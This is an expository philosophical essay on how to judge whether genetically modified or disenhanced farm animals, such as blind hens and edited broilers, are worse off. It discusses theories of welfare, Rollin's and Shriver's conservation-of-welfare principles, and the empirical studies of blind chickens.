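# Welfare comparisons for modified beings that have no unmodified counterpart

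## What is compared when we ask whether a modification made a being worse off?

Breeders and genetic engineers can change what sort of life an animal is able to have, for example by producing hornless cattle or hens that are blind from birth. Critics of such changes often say that the animal ends up worse off, and defenders often say that it ends up better off. Both sides are comparing the animal's welfare with something, but when the change came before the animal existed, it is hard to say what. It can't be the animal's own past, because the animal has never lived without the change. The problem comes mostly from the ethics of farm and laboratory animals, though writers on human embryos, disability and, more recently, AI systems have encountered versions of it.

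Much of the literature uses the term "disenhancement" for removing or reducing one of an animal's capacities, such as sight or the ability to suffer, often so that the animal fares better where people keep it. This definition leaves open how the change affects the animal's welfare, which is useful because people who argue for disenhancing an animal usually claim that it would be better off. Some philosophers would rather define the term by welfare, so that any change that improves the animal's prospects counts as an enhancement, whatever it takes away. That proposal is reasonable, but it means we would have to settle whether a hen is worse off before we could call her disenhanced.

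The debate grew out of farm-animal engineering in the 1980s. The American philosopher Bernard Rollin wrote a chapter, "The Frankenstein Thing", for a 1986 volume on the genetic engineering of farm animals, and later proposed the field's best-known rule, that an engineered animal should be no worse off than the stock it came from. In the same years, poultry scientists were studying a strain of chickens blind from birth. The strain later became philosophers' standard example because blind hens in crowded housing seem to peck one another less.

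These arguments were scattered across journals and edited volumes until Thompson (2008) drew them together in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*. Thompson, a philosopher of agriculture, was writing for a journal on the ethics of nanotechnology, a field then interested in making people cleverer. He pointed out that the same techniques might reduce or eliminate cognitive abilities in other vertebrates, and that a surprisingly large literature already discussed doing this to relieve suffering in laboratories and on industrial farms. Mainstream views of what people owe to animals supplied well-constructed arguments in favour, but these had not shifted the intuition that it is wrong. Attempts to turn that intuition into a doctrine kept falling into fallacies or assuming their conclusions. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* illustrates the conundrum with blind chickens and insentient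 cows. Creating them would reduce suffering in industrial agriculture, but most people still judge it wrong.

Gene editing has since made it practical to create such animals, and according to *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context*, biotechnology companies are now trying to produce them. The paper opposes this, partly by appeal to the relationship that farmers ought to have with their animals. That objection could succeed even if every altered animal were thriving. Claiming that the animal itself is worse off, by contrast, requires an account of welfare and something to compare the animal's welfare with.

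### Three accounts of welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A feature can be good without being good for the thing that has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Similarly, a hen's high egg yield may be good for the farmer without benefiting the hen. Welfare can also be negative, and a being can have low welfare at one time but a good life overall.

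Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, following an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which argues against this scheme, concedes that it is now standard. To see how the families differ, suppose engineers alter a line of hens. An ordinary hen about to lay looks for a nest, and becomes distressed when she finds none in a bare cage. The altered hens search in the same way and with the same effort, but failing to find a nest no longer feels bad. Nothing else about them changes.

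Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, which Jeremy Bentham measured by how intense the feelings are and how long they last. On this view the altered hens are better off, because they have lost an unpleasant feeling and kept their pleasures. The famous objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, though none of it would really happen. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. An older objection fits the animal debate better. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a soul waiting to be born can choose between eighty years as a human being and a barely sentient, faintly pleasant life as an oyster, of any length it likes. By Bentham's measure a long enough oyster life must be better, but many people say they would never choose it. Some disenhancements would make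 an animal slightly more like the oyster. Some hedonists accept that the oyster's life could be better and distrust the intuition against it.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what it wants. On this view the engineers have not made the hen better off, because she still wants a nest and still has none. The simplest version of the theory says that more satisfied desires always make a better life. Parfit's example of an addict challenges this version. The addict wakes every morning with a strong craving for a drug, has a free and endless supply, and gets no pleasure from taking it. He satisfies a desire every day but seems no better off. Theorists have responded by giving more weight to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires one would have if fully informed. Both responses suit people better than hens. Writers on animals also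 discuss needs, but a need that the animal never feels, such as for a vitamin, belongs more naturally with the third family.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for a being even if they consist in neither pleasure nor satisfied desire. For people, the list might include knowledge and friendship. Perfectionism, one version of the theory, explains the items as developments of human nature. Appleby and Sandøe (2002), in *Philosophical Debate on the Nature of Well-Being*, trace two ideas about animals to this family of theories. The first is that an animal should live a natural life, in keeping with its *telos*, Rollin's term for the genetically based needs and interests that make up its characteristic way of living. By that standard the altered hen seems worse off, because she still builds no nest and has lost part of a hen's normal response to lacking one. The second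 is that welfare is sound biological functioning. By that standard, whether she is better or worse off depends on whether the old distress was wearing down her body. Critics find the whole family élitist because it lets an outsider declare something good for a being that neither wants nor enjoys it. Hybrid theorists reply by counting the listed goods only where they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

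Appleby and Sandøe warn that people who study animals do not always say whether they treat satisfied preferences as welfare itself or only as a guide to feelings. With an ordinary hen this ambiguity may not matter much, because a researcher who sees her work hard to reach a nest box can infer that going without one is unpleasant. With the invented hen, the same test would suggest distress that isn't there, so a modification can make welfare tests unreliable as well as change the animal.

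Even a strictly scientific comparison requires a choice among these accounts. Palmer and Sandøe (2011), in *Animal ethics*, observe that every assessment of animal welfare rests on some assumption about what matters, such as avoiding suffering, having positive emotions or living naturally. The criteria overlap a good deal in practice, but *Understanding animal welfare* adds that pursuing any one of them single-mindedly may produce poor welfare by the others. A report that modified animals "have better welfare" is therefore incomplete unless it names the criterion used.

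Most philosophers apply a single theory of welfare to every creature whose life can go well or badly. A minority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, would use different theories for different groups, such as one for humans and another for other animals. If what is good for a being depends on its kind, an engineer who changes an animal's kind may also change the standard for judging its welfare. A hen from a blind line does badly by the standard for sighted hens but may do perfectly well by a standard fitted to her own line.

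### Five things to compare with

Suppose the theory of welfare is settled. The comparison still needs a second term, a comparator, and the literature offers roughly five.

The most familiar comparator is the being's own earlier life, which a vet uses when asking how a dog was last week. It is a rough guide to harm, because animals decline for reasons unrelated to what anyone did to them: an old dog may be worse than last year and still much better than it would be without its medicine. The vet really wants to know how the dog would be doing now if it had not been treated. The second comparator is therefore the life the being would otherwise have had. It supplies the standard meaning of harm, called comparative harm. Palmer (2012) explains in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?* that to harm a being is to leave it with a worse life than it would have had without the act.

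Both comparisons require the same individual in two conditions. Palmer separates two meanings of "the same" that are easily confused. Two Siamese cats may share nearly all their properties, which gives them a high degree of qualitative identity, but they are still two cats. Numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself. The comparisons require numerical identity, so a cat's earlier life, or the life it would otherwise have had, must belong to that very cat.

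The next two comparators need only similar animals. The parent stock is the line from which the modified line was made, and its practical advantage is that researchers can observe both lines in the same barn. The species norm is what members of the species usually have or can do. It is looser because it depends on which animals are counted. For chickens, the average bird in a modern shed and the wild junglefowl would give very different norms. An animal can also fall below the norm without anyone having taken anything from it.

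The last option is to compare the being's life with an absolute level, usually that of a life worth living. Palmer defines this as a life in which the intrinsically good states outweigh the intrinsically bad ones. Palmer grants that a life of exactly zero value could strictly count as "not worth living", but follows common usage and keeps the phrase for lives in which the bad outweighs the good. An absolute level requires no second life, real or imagined, so it also allows a non-comparative idea of harm, on which a being can be harmed by being put in a bad state whatever its alternatives were. Palmer accepts a narrow version of this idea, which covers only the creation of a being whose life is not worth living. Other writers count pain or disease as harms of this kind even in a life that is good on balance. An absolute level is a coarse measure, because two lives can both be above it even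 when one is far better than the other.

### Three blind hens

Three hypothetical hens live in the same barn with the same feed and company, and all are completely blind. The first could see until somebody blinded her as an adult. The second began as an ordinary embryo, which a technician altered in the egg so that her eyes never worked. The third comes from a blind line and hatched because a breeder chose to mate two birds that carried the trait.

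| Comparator | Hen blinded as an adult | Hen altered as an embryo | Hen bred from a blind line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own earlier life | Yes, a sighted one | No sighted life to look back to | No sighted life to look back to |
| The life she would otherwise have had | Yes, continued sight | Yes, sight from hatching | None, on the usual view |
| Parent stock | Yes, sighted | Yes, sighted | Yes, if traced back to sighted birds |
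| Norm of the species | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A life worth living | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hen blinded as an adult has every comparator, but her case is a poor measure of how much blindness harms hens in general. Some of her difficulty comes from losing a sense she had built her habits around, and a hen that has never seen doesn't have that difficulty.

For the hen altered as an embryo, the first row is empty but the second has an entry. The embryo already existed when the technician altered it, and assuming that the alteration left her the same individual, she would otherwise have hatched with working eyes. Palmer makes a similar point about treatment in a footnote, where she says that gene therapy after conception might make an unhealthy animal better off rather than replace it with a different one. If an intervention at that stage can benefit the hen, one can also harm her.

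The hen from the blind line is the difficult case. If the breeder had chosen a sighted pair, a different chick would have hatched and this hen would not have existed. This is an instance of the non-identity problem. Comparing her with her parents may not help either, since both may be blind. If so, the comparison could not show the effect of blindness, even if founding the line had made its birds much worse off. To learn about that effect, we have to compare her with the sighted birds from which the line was bred.

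If three blind hens lead much the same life, an observer cannot tell by looking which of them someone has made worse off, because that depends on their histories. Some readers will take this as a reason to distrust the comparative idea of harm, and others the feeling that the three cases must be alike.

### No fact, or no evidence

A comparison can fail in two ways that the table does not distinguish, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

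Sometimes there is no fact about how a modified being would have fared without the modification. On the usual view, the hen from the blind line could not have had a sighted life, so better instruments and longer studies could not show how she would have fared with sight.

In other cases there is a fact about how the unmodified life would have gone, but no direct evidence of it. The hen altered as an embryo would have had a sighted life of some definite quality, or at least of some likely quality, but she never lived it, so her behaviour cannot show whether she would have preferred it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar human case against simple desire theories. An orphan raised from childhood to be a monk can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the other two lives. His life might still have gone better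 outside, and his choice is almost no evidence that it wouldn't have.

People often say that a confined or altered animal has never known anything else. This is a fair reason to think that the animal does not miss what it lacks, but no reason to think that it lacks nothing worth having, because an animal can lack something good without showing any evidence of it.

The opposite mistake is to assume that more data could tell us how a being would have fared unmodified when there is no such fact. Suppose researchers study sighted hens from the same stock as the embryo-altered hen, kept in the same conditions. Their observations are indirect evidence of the life she would have had. They are not evidence about an alternative life for the hen from the blind line, because she had none. They can show whether she fares worse than sighted hens, which may matter a great deal morally, but not that anyone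 made her worse off.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that she must be doing well. She could be miserable and still not have been made worse off, because that means only that she did not lose a better life. Whether her life is worth living is a separate question, and most theories of welfare allow that it has an answer. To answer it, someone would have to weigh the good and bad in the life of a bird who has never lived any other way and cannot describe her life.

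## What does the rule that a modified animal must be no worse off require?

Rollin chose the parent stock as the comparator. *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock* (Shriver, 2020) quotes his principle of conservation of welfare, which applies to "any animals that are genetically engineered for human use". Once they have their new traits, these animals should be "no worse off, in terms of suffering", than their "parent stock" was before the new genetic material was inserted.

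The Beltsville pigs are an easy case for the rule. Researchers gave them the gene for human growth hormone, and they grew leaner and faster. But they were also lethargic and lame, and had gastric ulcers, heart disease, degenerative joint disease and pneumonia. Rollin cited them when he explained his rule at a 2005 workshop, which the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Exploring the Moral and Ethical Aspects of Genetically Engineered and Cloned Animals* summarises. He said genetic engineers had accepted the rule. Biomedical researchers had not, because many of the animals they want to engineer are meant to have a human disease.

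The pigs break the rule on any reading. Most proposed modifications have less obvious effects, so whether they break the rule can depend on its exact wording.

### Where the rule came from

Shriver dates the principle to Rollin's 1995 book, *The Frankenstein Syndrome*. Thompson, in *Research ethics for animal biotechnology*, dates it to Rollin's 1986 chapter, "The Frankenstein Thing". They can both be right if the chapter contained the idea and the book developed it, which would fit Thompson's description of the book as extending Rollin's analysis without substantially changing it. But Thompson paraphrases the chapter rather than quoting it, so we can't tell from his account whether Rollin was already using the principle's name.

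The sentence that Shriver quotes may not come from the book he cites. He gives page 169 of the 1995 book, but the book's section on the principle starts at page 176. Kramer and Meijboom (2021), in *Using Breeding Technologies to Improve Farm Animal Welfare*, locate the principle on page 169 of a later chapter by Rollin, *On telos and genetic engineering* (1998), so the sentence may come from that chapter. The source matters because the two versions of the principle may differ. According to Bavidge's (1996) review of *The Frankenstein Syndrome*, the book compares engineered animals with how they would have fared if nobody had engineered them, which is different from comparing them with their parents.

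Between the book and the chapter, Rollin published *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture* (1996), which offered conservation of welfare to animal scientists as a plausible moral rule. By 1998, on Kramer and Meijboom's account, the rule had three parts. A genetic change is wrong if it lowers welfare, right if it raises welfare, and neutral if it does neither. The wording that Shriver quotes only forbids certain changes, whereas the three-part version also classes the changes it allows as right or neutral. It doesn't specify whether breeders ought to make "right" changes or are only permitted to.

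| Version | What it measures | What it compares the animal with |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 chapter, in Thompson's paraphrase | Suffering and frustration | Traditionally bred animals |
| 1995 book, in Bavidge's paraphrase | How well off the animals are | The same animals, had nobody engineered them |
| Wording quoted by Shriver | Suffering | The parent stock before the change |
| Three-part form, in Kramer and Meijboom's paraphrase | Welfare, understood as met needs and interests | Welfare without the change |
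| 2005 talk, in the Pew Initiative's summary | How well off the animals are | Their parents |

### Suffering, or unmet needs

The phrase "in terms of suffering" is narrower than Rollin's own view of welfare. Kramer and Meijboom read him as holding that an animal fares badly whenever it cannot satisfy the needs and interests that make up its telos, whether or not it feels bad. Their example is a pig kept alone in a small space. It can't do what pigs do, so it isn't living a good pig's life, even if it has stopped minding.

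Rollin used the word "suffering" broadly. At the workshop he counted fear, frustration and social isolation as well as pain, and said that failing to satisfy basic drives can cause suffering. For ordinary animals, judging welfare by suffering therefore gives mostly the same results as judging it by met needs, because an animal that can't meet a strong need usually feels the lack. The results can differ for animals altered not to feel it. The hypothetical hens that no longer mind lacking a nest would count as better off under the wording that Shriver quotes, but the change would be neutral by the standard of met needs, because their need would still go unmet.

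Beaks provide a more realistic case. Farmers trim the beaks of chickens so that the birds injure one another less, and trimming hurts. Chickens born with blunt beaks would be spared the pain. They might still have an interest in pecking in ways that take a sharp beak, though, and if so, Kramer and Meijboom argue, Rollin's view of welfare makes the genetic change barely an improvement on the blade. (Rollin would also let breeders remove the need to peck, which raises questions of its own.)

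A further problem is that a modification can reduce pleasure without adding suffering. If hens were modified to enjoy dust-bathing less, but not to find it unpleasant, they would suffer no more than before, so the modification would pass. Most people would still say that the hens had lost something, and a rule for conserving welfare ought to count that loss.

### Which parents

"Parent stock" may mean the two animals that a breeder mated, or the line as it was before anyone modified it. The two meanings differ little for the first modification of an old line. By the fifth, the parents carry four earlier modifications, and the original line may no longer exist. Thompson's paraphrase uses a third comparator, traditionally bred animals, which breeders also keep changing.

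In the poultry trade, "parent stock" also has a technical sense, meaning the adult birds whose chicks are raised for meat. Farmers restrict these birds' feed, so they go hungry. Taken literally, the rule would compare a young bird that eats as much as it likes with a hungry adult, and the young bird could look well off even if it was in poor shape for its age. It makes more sense to compare birds of the same age and sex from different lines.

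### Shriver's revision

Adam Shriver, a philosopher then at Oxford, thought gene editing had made the old wording out of date. Editing tools can switch off or alter a gene without adding new genetic material. An edit can also give an animal a trait that some members of its species already have, such as hornlessness in cattle. A company could therefore claim that the rule, read literally, did not apply to its animals. Shriver also dropped "for human use", because an animal modified to benefit an ecosystem can suffer just as much. His version covers animals "genetically modified through the use of genetic technology, for purposes other than research", and still requires them to be no worse off, in terms of suffering, than the parent stock.

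The exception for research is the largest change. Shriver argues that the gains from research could outweigh harms confined to a few highly controlled laboratories. The exception removes the conflict that had troubled Rollin most. Bavidge describes mice that researchers engineer to have Lesch-Nyhan syndrome, a severe inherited disease, and finds it hard to see how such a life could be in any animal's interest. According to Bavidge, the best Rollin could recommend was that, where the suffering would be devastating and the research allowed it, scientists make the animals decerebrate so that they could not suffer.

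Shriver's exception is open to two objections. Keeping the harm inside a laboratory limits how many animals suffer, but not how badly each one suffers. The exception also affects farming, because every edited farm line begins in a laboratory. Kramer and Meijboom point out that editing may well harm some of the animals used at that stage. Under the exception, the founders of a new line would lack the protection that their descendants had.

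Even outside research, Shriver doesn't regard the principle as absolute. He accepts that people might have to break it to prevent a catastrophe or greater suffering, and compares it to the rules against killing and stealing, which also have exceptions.

Shriver wants the principle in law or regulation because he expects voluntary compliance to fail. Even if most producers protect their animals, one that adopts an edit that raises efficiency and lowers welfare can undersell the others, who then have to copy it or lose business. Shoppers might object if they knew, but Shriver thinks it can take them years or even decades to notice that their food no longer fits their values. When they do, he expects them to be angrier than they were about earlier farming scandals. People may forgive a farmer who struggles to build a barn that suits an animal's nature, but that excuse isn't open to a producer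 who designed the animal too. This prediction about public trust is plausible, and the argument from competition doesn't depend on it, but Shriver bases it on how people think of farming and offers no direct evidence.

### Trading one change against another

Shriver's version allows a modification that makes animals worse off if another modification makes up for it. The resulting animal, with all its changes, must not suffer more than the parent stock.

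Suppose we could score the suffering in a chicken's life in points, with fewer points being better. All scores here and below are invented. In the parent line, nine birds in ten stay healthy and score 25 each. The tenth catches a painful disease and scores 175. The average is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 175 = 40.

A breeder wants an edit for faster growth, which strains the legs and adds 12 points to every bird's score. The average would rise to 52, so the rule forbids the edit. A different edit would make the birds completely resistant to the disease, and every bird would score 25. With both edits, every bird would score 25 + 12 = 37. This is 3 points better than the parent line's average, so the rule allows the two edits together.

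The sum is accurate only if each edit has the same effect with or without the other, which may not be true. If fast growth lowered the resistant birds' score by 18 points instead of 12, they would score 43 and the pair of edits would fail. Someone therefore has to study birds that carry both edits, rather than just add up results from two separate trials.

The sum also relies on averages. Nine-tenths of the parent line scored 25 and every edited bird scores 37, so every edited bird suffers more than most of the parent line did. In return, no edited bird suffers from the disease. Someone choosing for a chick without knowing whether it would fall ill might well accept this. But neither Rollin's wording nor Shriver's specifies that the average is what counts, and a rule that protected the typical bird would forbid the same pair of edits.

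The order of the edits can matter too. If the breeder makes both at once, the birds score 37 against their parents' 40, and pass. If the breeder first makes the line resistant and adds fast growth years later, the immediate parents score 25, and the same birds fail. Using the original line as the comparator removes this oddity, because 37 is below 40 in either case. But it also lets producers use an earlier welfare gain to offset the harm of faster growth later. Comparing each generation with its immediate parents prevents this.

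The largest credits would come from reducing an animal's ability to suffer. Shriver mentions animals that have a weaker capacity for suffering, have high levels of natural opioids, or feel nothing. He calls these proposals much more speculative than disease resistance and accepts that it would be very hard to be certain they had worked. A bird that really felt nothing would score zero, so no further edit could break a rule about suffering. Rollin accepted this consequence. When a workshop participant asked whether it would be acceptable to breed a decerebrate chicken that was just one big breast, he said yes, provided it did not matter to the animal, and added that it would not really be a chicken anyway.

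### How the bar can sink

Comparing animals with their immediate parents is a seriously flawed test because the parents may already be badly off. The rule covers genetic engineering and editing but not selective breeding. Breeders can therefore make a line worse off between two edits without breaking the rule, and the second edit then has a lower standard to meet.

| Step (invented scores) | Average suffering | Against immediate parents | Against the original line |
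|---|---|---|---|
| Original line | 40 | | |
| First edit, no effect on suffering | 40 | Equal, passes | Equal, passes |
| Twenty years of selection for growth | 60 | Rule does not apply | Rule does not apply |
| Second edit, slightly stronger legs | 57 | 3 better, passes | 17 worse, fails |

Holding every edit to the standard of the original line would do harm in this example. The second edit helps the birds, and if the rule forbade it, the breeder would go on producing unedited birds that scored 60. The twenty years of selection caused the damage, so a fixed comparator can remedy it only if the rule also covers selection.

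A fixed comparator works better when the edits themselves cause the losses. Suppose a trial can reliably detect a difference of 5 points or more, and each new edit adds 3 points. Eight successive edits would raise the line's score from 40 to 64, but comparing the animals with their immediate parents after each edit would show no difference. A comparison with the original line would reveal a 6-point difference at the second edit.

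Actual welfare studies can miss small losses in the same way. Thompson mentions a 1996 study that found no significant differences between genetically engineered sheep and control sheep. Such a result is evidence against large harms, but it does not show that there was no loss. A stricter rule would require the developer to show that any loss was smaller than a stated amount, and to keep a flock of the original line for comparison.

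### Broiler chickens

Breeding has made broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, much heavier without any genetic engineering. Zuidhof, Schneider, Carney and colleagues raised birds from two University of Alberta flocks, one unselected for growth since 1957 and the other since 1978, alongside a commercial strain from 2005, all on the same modern feeding programme (*Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, 2014). At 56 days the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kg, the 1978 birds 1.8 kg and the 2005 birds 4.2 kg.

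Leg problems are better evidence of suffering than weight is. Knowles, Kestin, Haslam and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, assessed the walking of 51,000 birds in British flocks at an average age of 40 days. Of these birds, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk. Genetic strain was one of the risk factors, but so were diet and lighting, so the leg problems can't all be blamed on breeding.

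Breeders could end up with lame birds without wanting them. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock*, explain how selection causes similar unintended harm in cattle, pigs and sheep. Growth is easy to record and fairly heritable, so selection changes it quickly. Health and welfare are harder or more expensive to record, and breeding programmes neglected them. For example, beef cattle with the "double-muscled" trait carry more meat, but they have more difficult births and fewer of their calves survive. Sandøe, Nielsen and colleagues (1999), in *Staying good while playing God! The ethics of breeding farm animals*, describe a similar pattern across farm animals, in which each generation matures faster or yields more than the last and the animals' quality of life suffers severely.

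Shriver accepts that fast-growing broilers would fail his principle's standard, but the principle doesn't apply to them because breeders produced them by selection. A company that edits a modern broiler can therefore use the modern broiler as the parent stock for comparison. The edited birds pass if they are no lamer than today's birds, although a comparison with the 1957 line might give a very different result. Researchers could make that comparison with living birds because the Alberta flock survived for decades.

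### Is the rule unfair to genetic technology?

Defenders of gene editing can use the broiler case to object that if society lets breeders produce lame birds by selection, it seems arbitrary to forbid a laboratory from producing birds that are no worse off. Shriver agrees that the principle is stricter than the standards people apply to other uses of animals, but he replies that we should raise those standards and leave the principle as it is. If causing avoidable suffering is wrong, it is wrong whether the suffering results from gene editing or selective breeding.

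This answers the charge of inconsistency, because tightening the looser standard would remove it. Until that happens, the rule does less for the animals. A company that can't use gene editing to produce a bird that grows faster and is more prone to lameness may produce much the same bird by selective breeding, in which case the rule changes the method without making any bird better off.

Speed is one reason to be stricter with genetic technology while the other standards catch up. According to Bavidge, Rollin believed that the choice of process matters, partly because selection "in the fast lane" can have unpredictable and unwelcome results. Shriver adds that precise tools make it easier to pursue one profitable trait, so he expects little improvement in welfare unless developers make welfare a priority. But precision can also help animals, since gene editing can directly target disease resistance.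 In *Transgenesis in Animal Agriculture*, Greger (2010) warns of what will follow if the industry keeps putting productivity ahead of physical fitness, but also looks for ways biotechnology could improve welfare.

Speed doesn't clearly separate editing from breeding either. In genomic selection, breeders read animals' DNA to choose which of them to mate, but they don't alter it. Kramer and Meijboom report fears that this will speed up breeding for profitable traits that harm welfare. Genomic selection is a genetic technology, but it is doubtful that the resulting animals count as "genetically modified" under Shriver's wording. A rule that applied to any new commercial line, however its breeders made it, would avoid the question. Shriver's reply to the objection gives some support to such a rule, since he recommends similar principles for other human dealings with animals.

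### When the parent stock already suffers

Even a rule that covered every method of breeding would forbid only changes that make animals worse off. Suppose the birds in the invented line, which average 60 points, have miserable lives. The rule would permit an edit that changed the colour of their feathers and left their average at 60. Yet it would forbid an edit that worsened a thriving line's average from 5 points to 8, although those birds would still have far better lives than the miserable ones. Under the rule, only the size and direction of a change matter, not how well off the animals were before it.

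Shriver's moral argument is more demanding than his rule. He says that we do wrong if we could prevent suffering with little or no sacrifice and fail to do so. If a cheap and safe edit would strengthen the legs of the miserable birds, a company that edited only their feathers would comply with the rule but, by this argument, still do wrong. A participant at the 2005 workshop made a similar point about ordinary breeding, suggesting that people who could breed a predisposition to disease out of their animals but choose not to may be committing "sins of omission".

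Thompson finds a second principle alongside conservation in Rollin's 1986 chapter and suggests calling it the "improvement of welfare" principle. Under it, people should use biotechnology to make animals less likely to suffer in the settings where they will live. If it is a duty, then a "right" change in the three-part form is one that breeders ought to make, at least when it costs little. But the principle doesn't specify how much improvement is enough, so a company could satisfy it with a very small one.

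A reasonable defence of the modest rule is that misery caused by the barn should be fixed by changing the barn, not by a rule about genetics. Rollin had some sympathy with this. When asked at the workshop how to choose between altering animals and altering farms, he suggested that it might be easier and wiser to return to less harsh systems than to adapt animals to industrial ones. The defence is weaker for a company that designs a new line specifically for the harsh system, because the company knows how its birds will live and keeps producing them.

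An absolute minimum would fill part of this gap. The rule could forbid making any animal whose life would not be worth living, however its parents fared. A minimum alone would let a thriving line decline until its members' lives were barely worth living, but conservation of welfare prevents that decline. The two requirements therefore work better together. Even so, the minimum would rule out only the worst lives, and many farmed animals may suffer a good deal and still have lives above it.

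## In which surroundings should the two animals be compared?

A modified hen may do better than a hen from her parent stock in one barn and worse in another. In a shed where hens injure one another by pecking, a change that stops the pecking may leave the modified hen better off. In a small flock with litter to scratch in, where hens seldom hurt each other, the same change may harm her without benefiting her. Neither Rollin's rule nor Shriver's revision of it specifies which surroundings to use for the comparison.

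Philosophers have mostly argued about this using blind hens. Researchers have kept several blind strains for decades and compared them with sighted birds. These comparisons are between two groups of hens, so they don't depend on whether any blind hen could herself have been sighted.

### What the blind hens did better

Philosophers usually cite a 1985 paper by Ahmed Ali and Kimberly Cheng, who worked with Rhode Island Reds at the University of British Columbia. Some of their birds had two copies of a mutation called *rc*. Chicks with two copies lose their rods and cones, the retinal cells that detect light, before they hatch. The sighted hens in the comparison carried one copy, which doesn't cause blindness, so they were a closer match to the blind hens than hens from an unrelated flock would have been.

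In his thesis, *The effect of ’rc’ mutation on the performance of chickens*, Ali (1983) gave each bird either 1,000 or 2,000 square centimetres of space. The smaller space is a little over one and a half sheets of A4 paper. He also used two flock sizes and two replications. Over two months, the blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs than the sighted hens and needed 44.1 g less feed per bird per day. Cheng (2026), in *The Effect of Blindness on the Development of Fear Response in Chickens*, gives the same two figures for the 1985 paper, so the thesis and the paper probably describe the same experiment.

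Egg production and feed intake are weak evidence of welfare. Ali concluded that the blind hens spent less energy on things other than laying, which could be true whether or not they liked sitting still. His other measurements are more relevant. The blind hens had less damage to their feathers and combs, and they interacted less. But *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) reports that the physiological measurements showed no difference in stress between the two groups. Ali himself called the evidence of lower stress circumstantial.

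Ali also found that density and flock size affected the blind hens' performance less than the sighted hens', so the gap between the two depended on how he housed them. This result seems to concern production rather than welfare, but it is a reason to expect that a welfare comparison would depend on housing too.

### What they did worse

Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, compared chicks from a different blind strain, called *beg*, with sighted chicks from the same parents. They started with 24 of each, in pens of six. Five blind chicks in one pen died within a week. The remaining blind chicks were 4.7% lighter than the sighted ones at two weeks and 7.4% lighter at six weeks. They stayed further apart, on average 43 cm from their nearest neighbour compared with 28 cm for sighted chicks, and less often did the same thing at the same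 time. They pecked less at their surroundings and often bumped into the walls and each other. They also preened more, which can be a sign of frustration.

One of the tests seemed to favour the blind chicks. Sighted chicks peeped more behind a solid partition than when they could see their pen mates through wire mesh, while blind chicks behaved much the same in both conditions. Great distress can make a chick go quiet, but Collins and colleagues think it more likely that the blind chicks were less aware of their companions and so missed them less. If so, they were spared some distress because they got less from company.

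Sandøe and colleagues combine these findings with a follow-up experiment on adults as well as chicks. Sighted adult hens spent 21.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings. Hens that went blind while growing up spent 13.6%, and *beg* hens, which are blind from hatching, spent 8.2%. Nearly 30% of the *beg* birds died, compared with 4% of the sighted birds. Hocking, Haldane and colleagues appear to have later published this experiment as *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch* (2015). The sighted birds were White Leghorns from a separate line, so some of the difference may be due to ancestry rather than sight.

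Not every blind strain does so badly. Cheng raised 180 blind *rc* chicks and 180 sighted ones, and blindness had no significant effect on their weight. The blind chicks soon found their feed and water by walking in circles. Collins and colleagues had classed circle walking as abnormal and a possible sign of poor welfare, while Cheng describes it as exploring. Cheng's blind birds also lay still for less time after someone turned them on their backs, a standard sign of lower fear in chickens. But the *rc* mutation also disrupts chemical signalling in the brain, and Cheng warns that this could explain part of the result. A breeder who used *rc* to produce blind hens would also disrupt this signalling.

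Some of the difficulties came from equipment designed for birds that can see. According to The Poultry Site's *Researcher Delves Into Why Naturally Blind Chickens Perform Better* (2007), one research team had to replace its nipple drinkers with hard cups, which blind birds could find more easily. Its blind birds also settled in better when they had sighted birds to follow. For the first two weeks, Collins and colleagues took care that their blind chicks could find food and water, which would be hard on a farm with thousands of birds. So a hen's surroundings include the equipment, the staff and the other hens, as well as the space.

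Sandøe and colleagues suggest that the early and later studies conflict because the sighted hens in the 1985 study may have pecked one another so badly that the blind hens seemed to fare well by comparison. They conclude that blind hens are unlikely to fare better than sighted ones in modern egg production.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If the proposal is to put blind hens in sheds where sighted hens injure each other, injured sighted hens are the right comparison. The chicks that Collins and colleagues studied lived in small pens, with at least 2,500 square centimetres each. Their results are fairly good evidence that blindness is bad for chickens in decent surroundings, at least in the *beg* strain. They don't show whether blindness is worse than being a sighted hen in a bad shed, and Collins and colleagues allow that in some systems it may be "the lesser of two evils".

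### The blind hens' challenge

No commercial breeder has taken up the idea of blind hens, but it has become a standard objection to the view that only welfare matters in how we treat animals. Sandøe and colleagues call this the blind hens' challenge and find it in a 2011 text by the animal welfare scientist John Webster. The objection is that if only welfare matters, any change that makes hens better off is an improvement on current practice. Blind hens would be better off, but breeding them is not an improvement, so something besides welfare matters.

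Sandøe and colleagues doubt that blind hens would be better off, for the reasons above, but they accept that some other disenhancement might succeed. They also reply, more generally, that an option can be better than current practice and still be the wrong choice if a third option is better than both. They compare blind hens with enriched cages, which have perches, a nest and a dust-bathing area. Someone could think these cages are the least bad housing now available and still oppose them, because they may delay the development of a free-range system with equally few deaths. Someone who cares only about welfare could oppose blind hens for the same reason.

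This reply holds only if people would probably find a better solution if they didn't use blind hens, and if using blind hens would probably hinder that. Sandøe and colleagues say that the mere possibility of a better solution is not enough.

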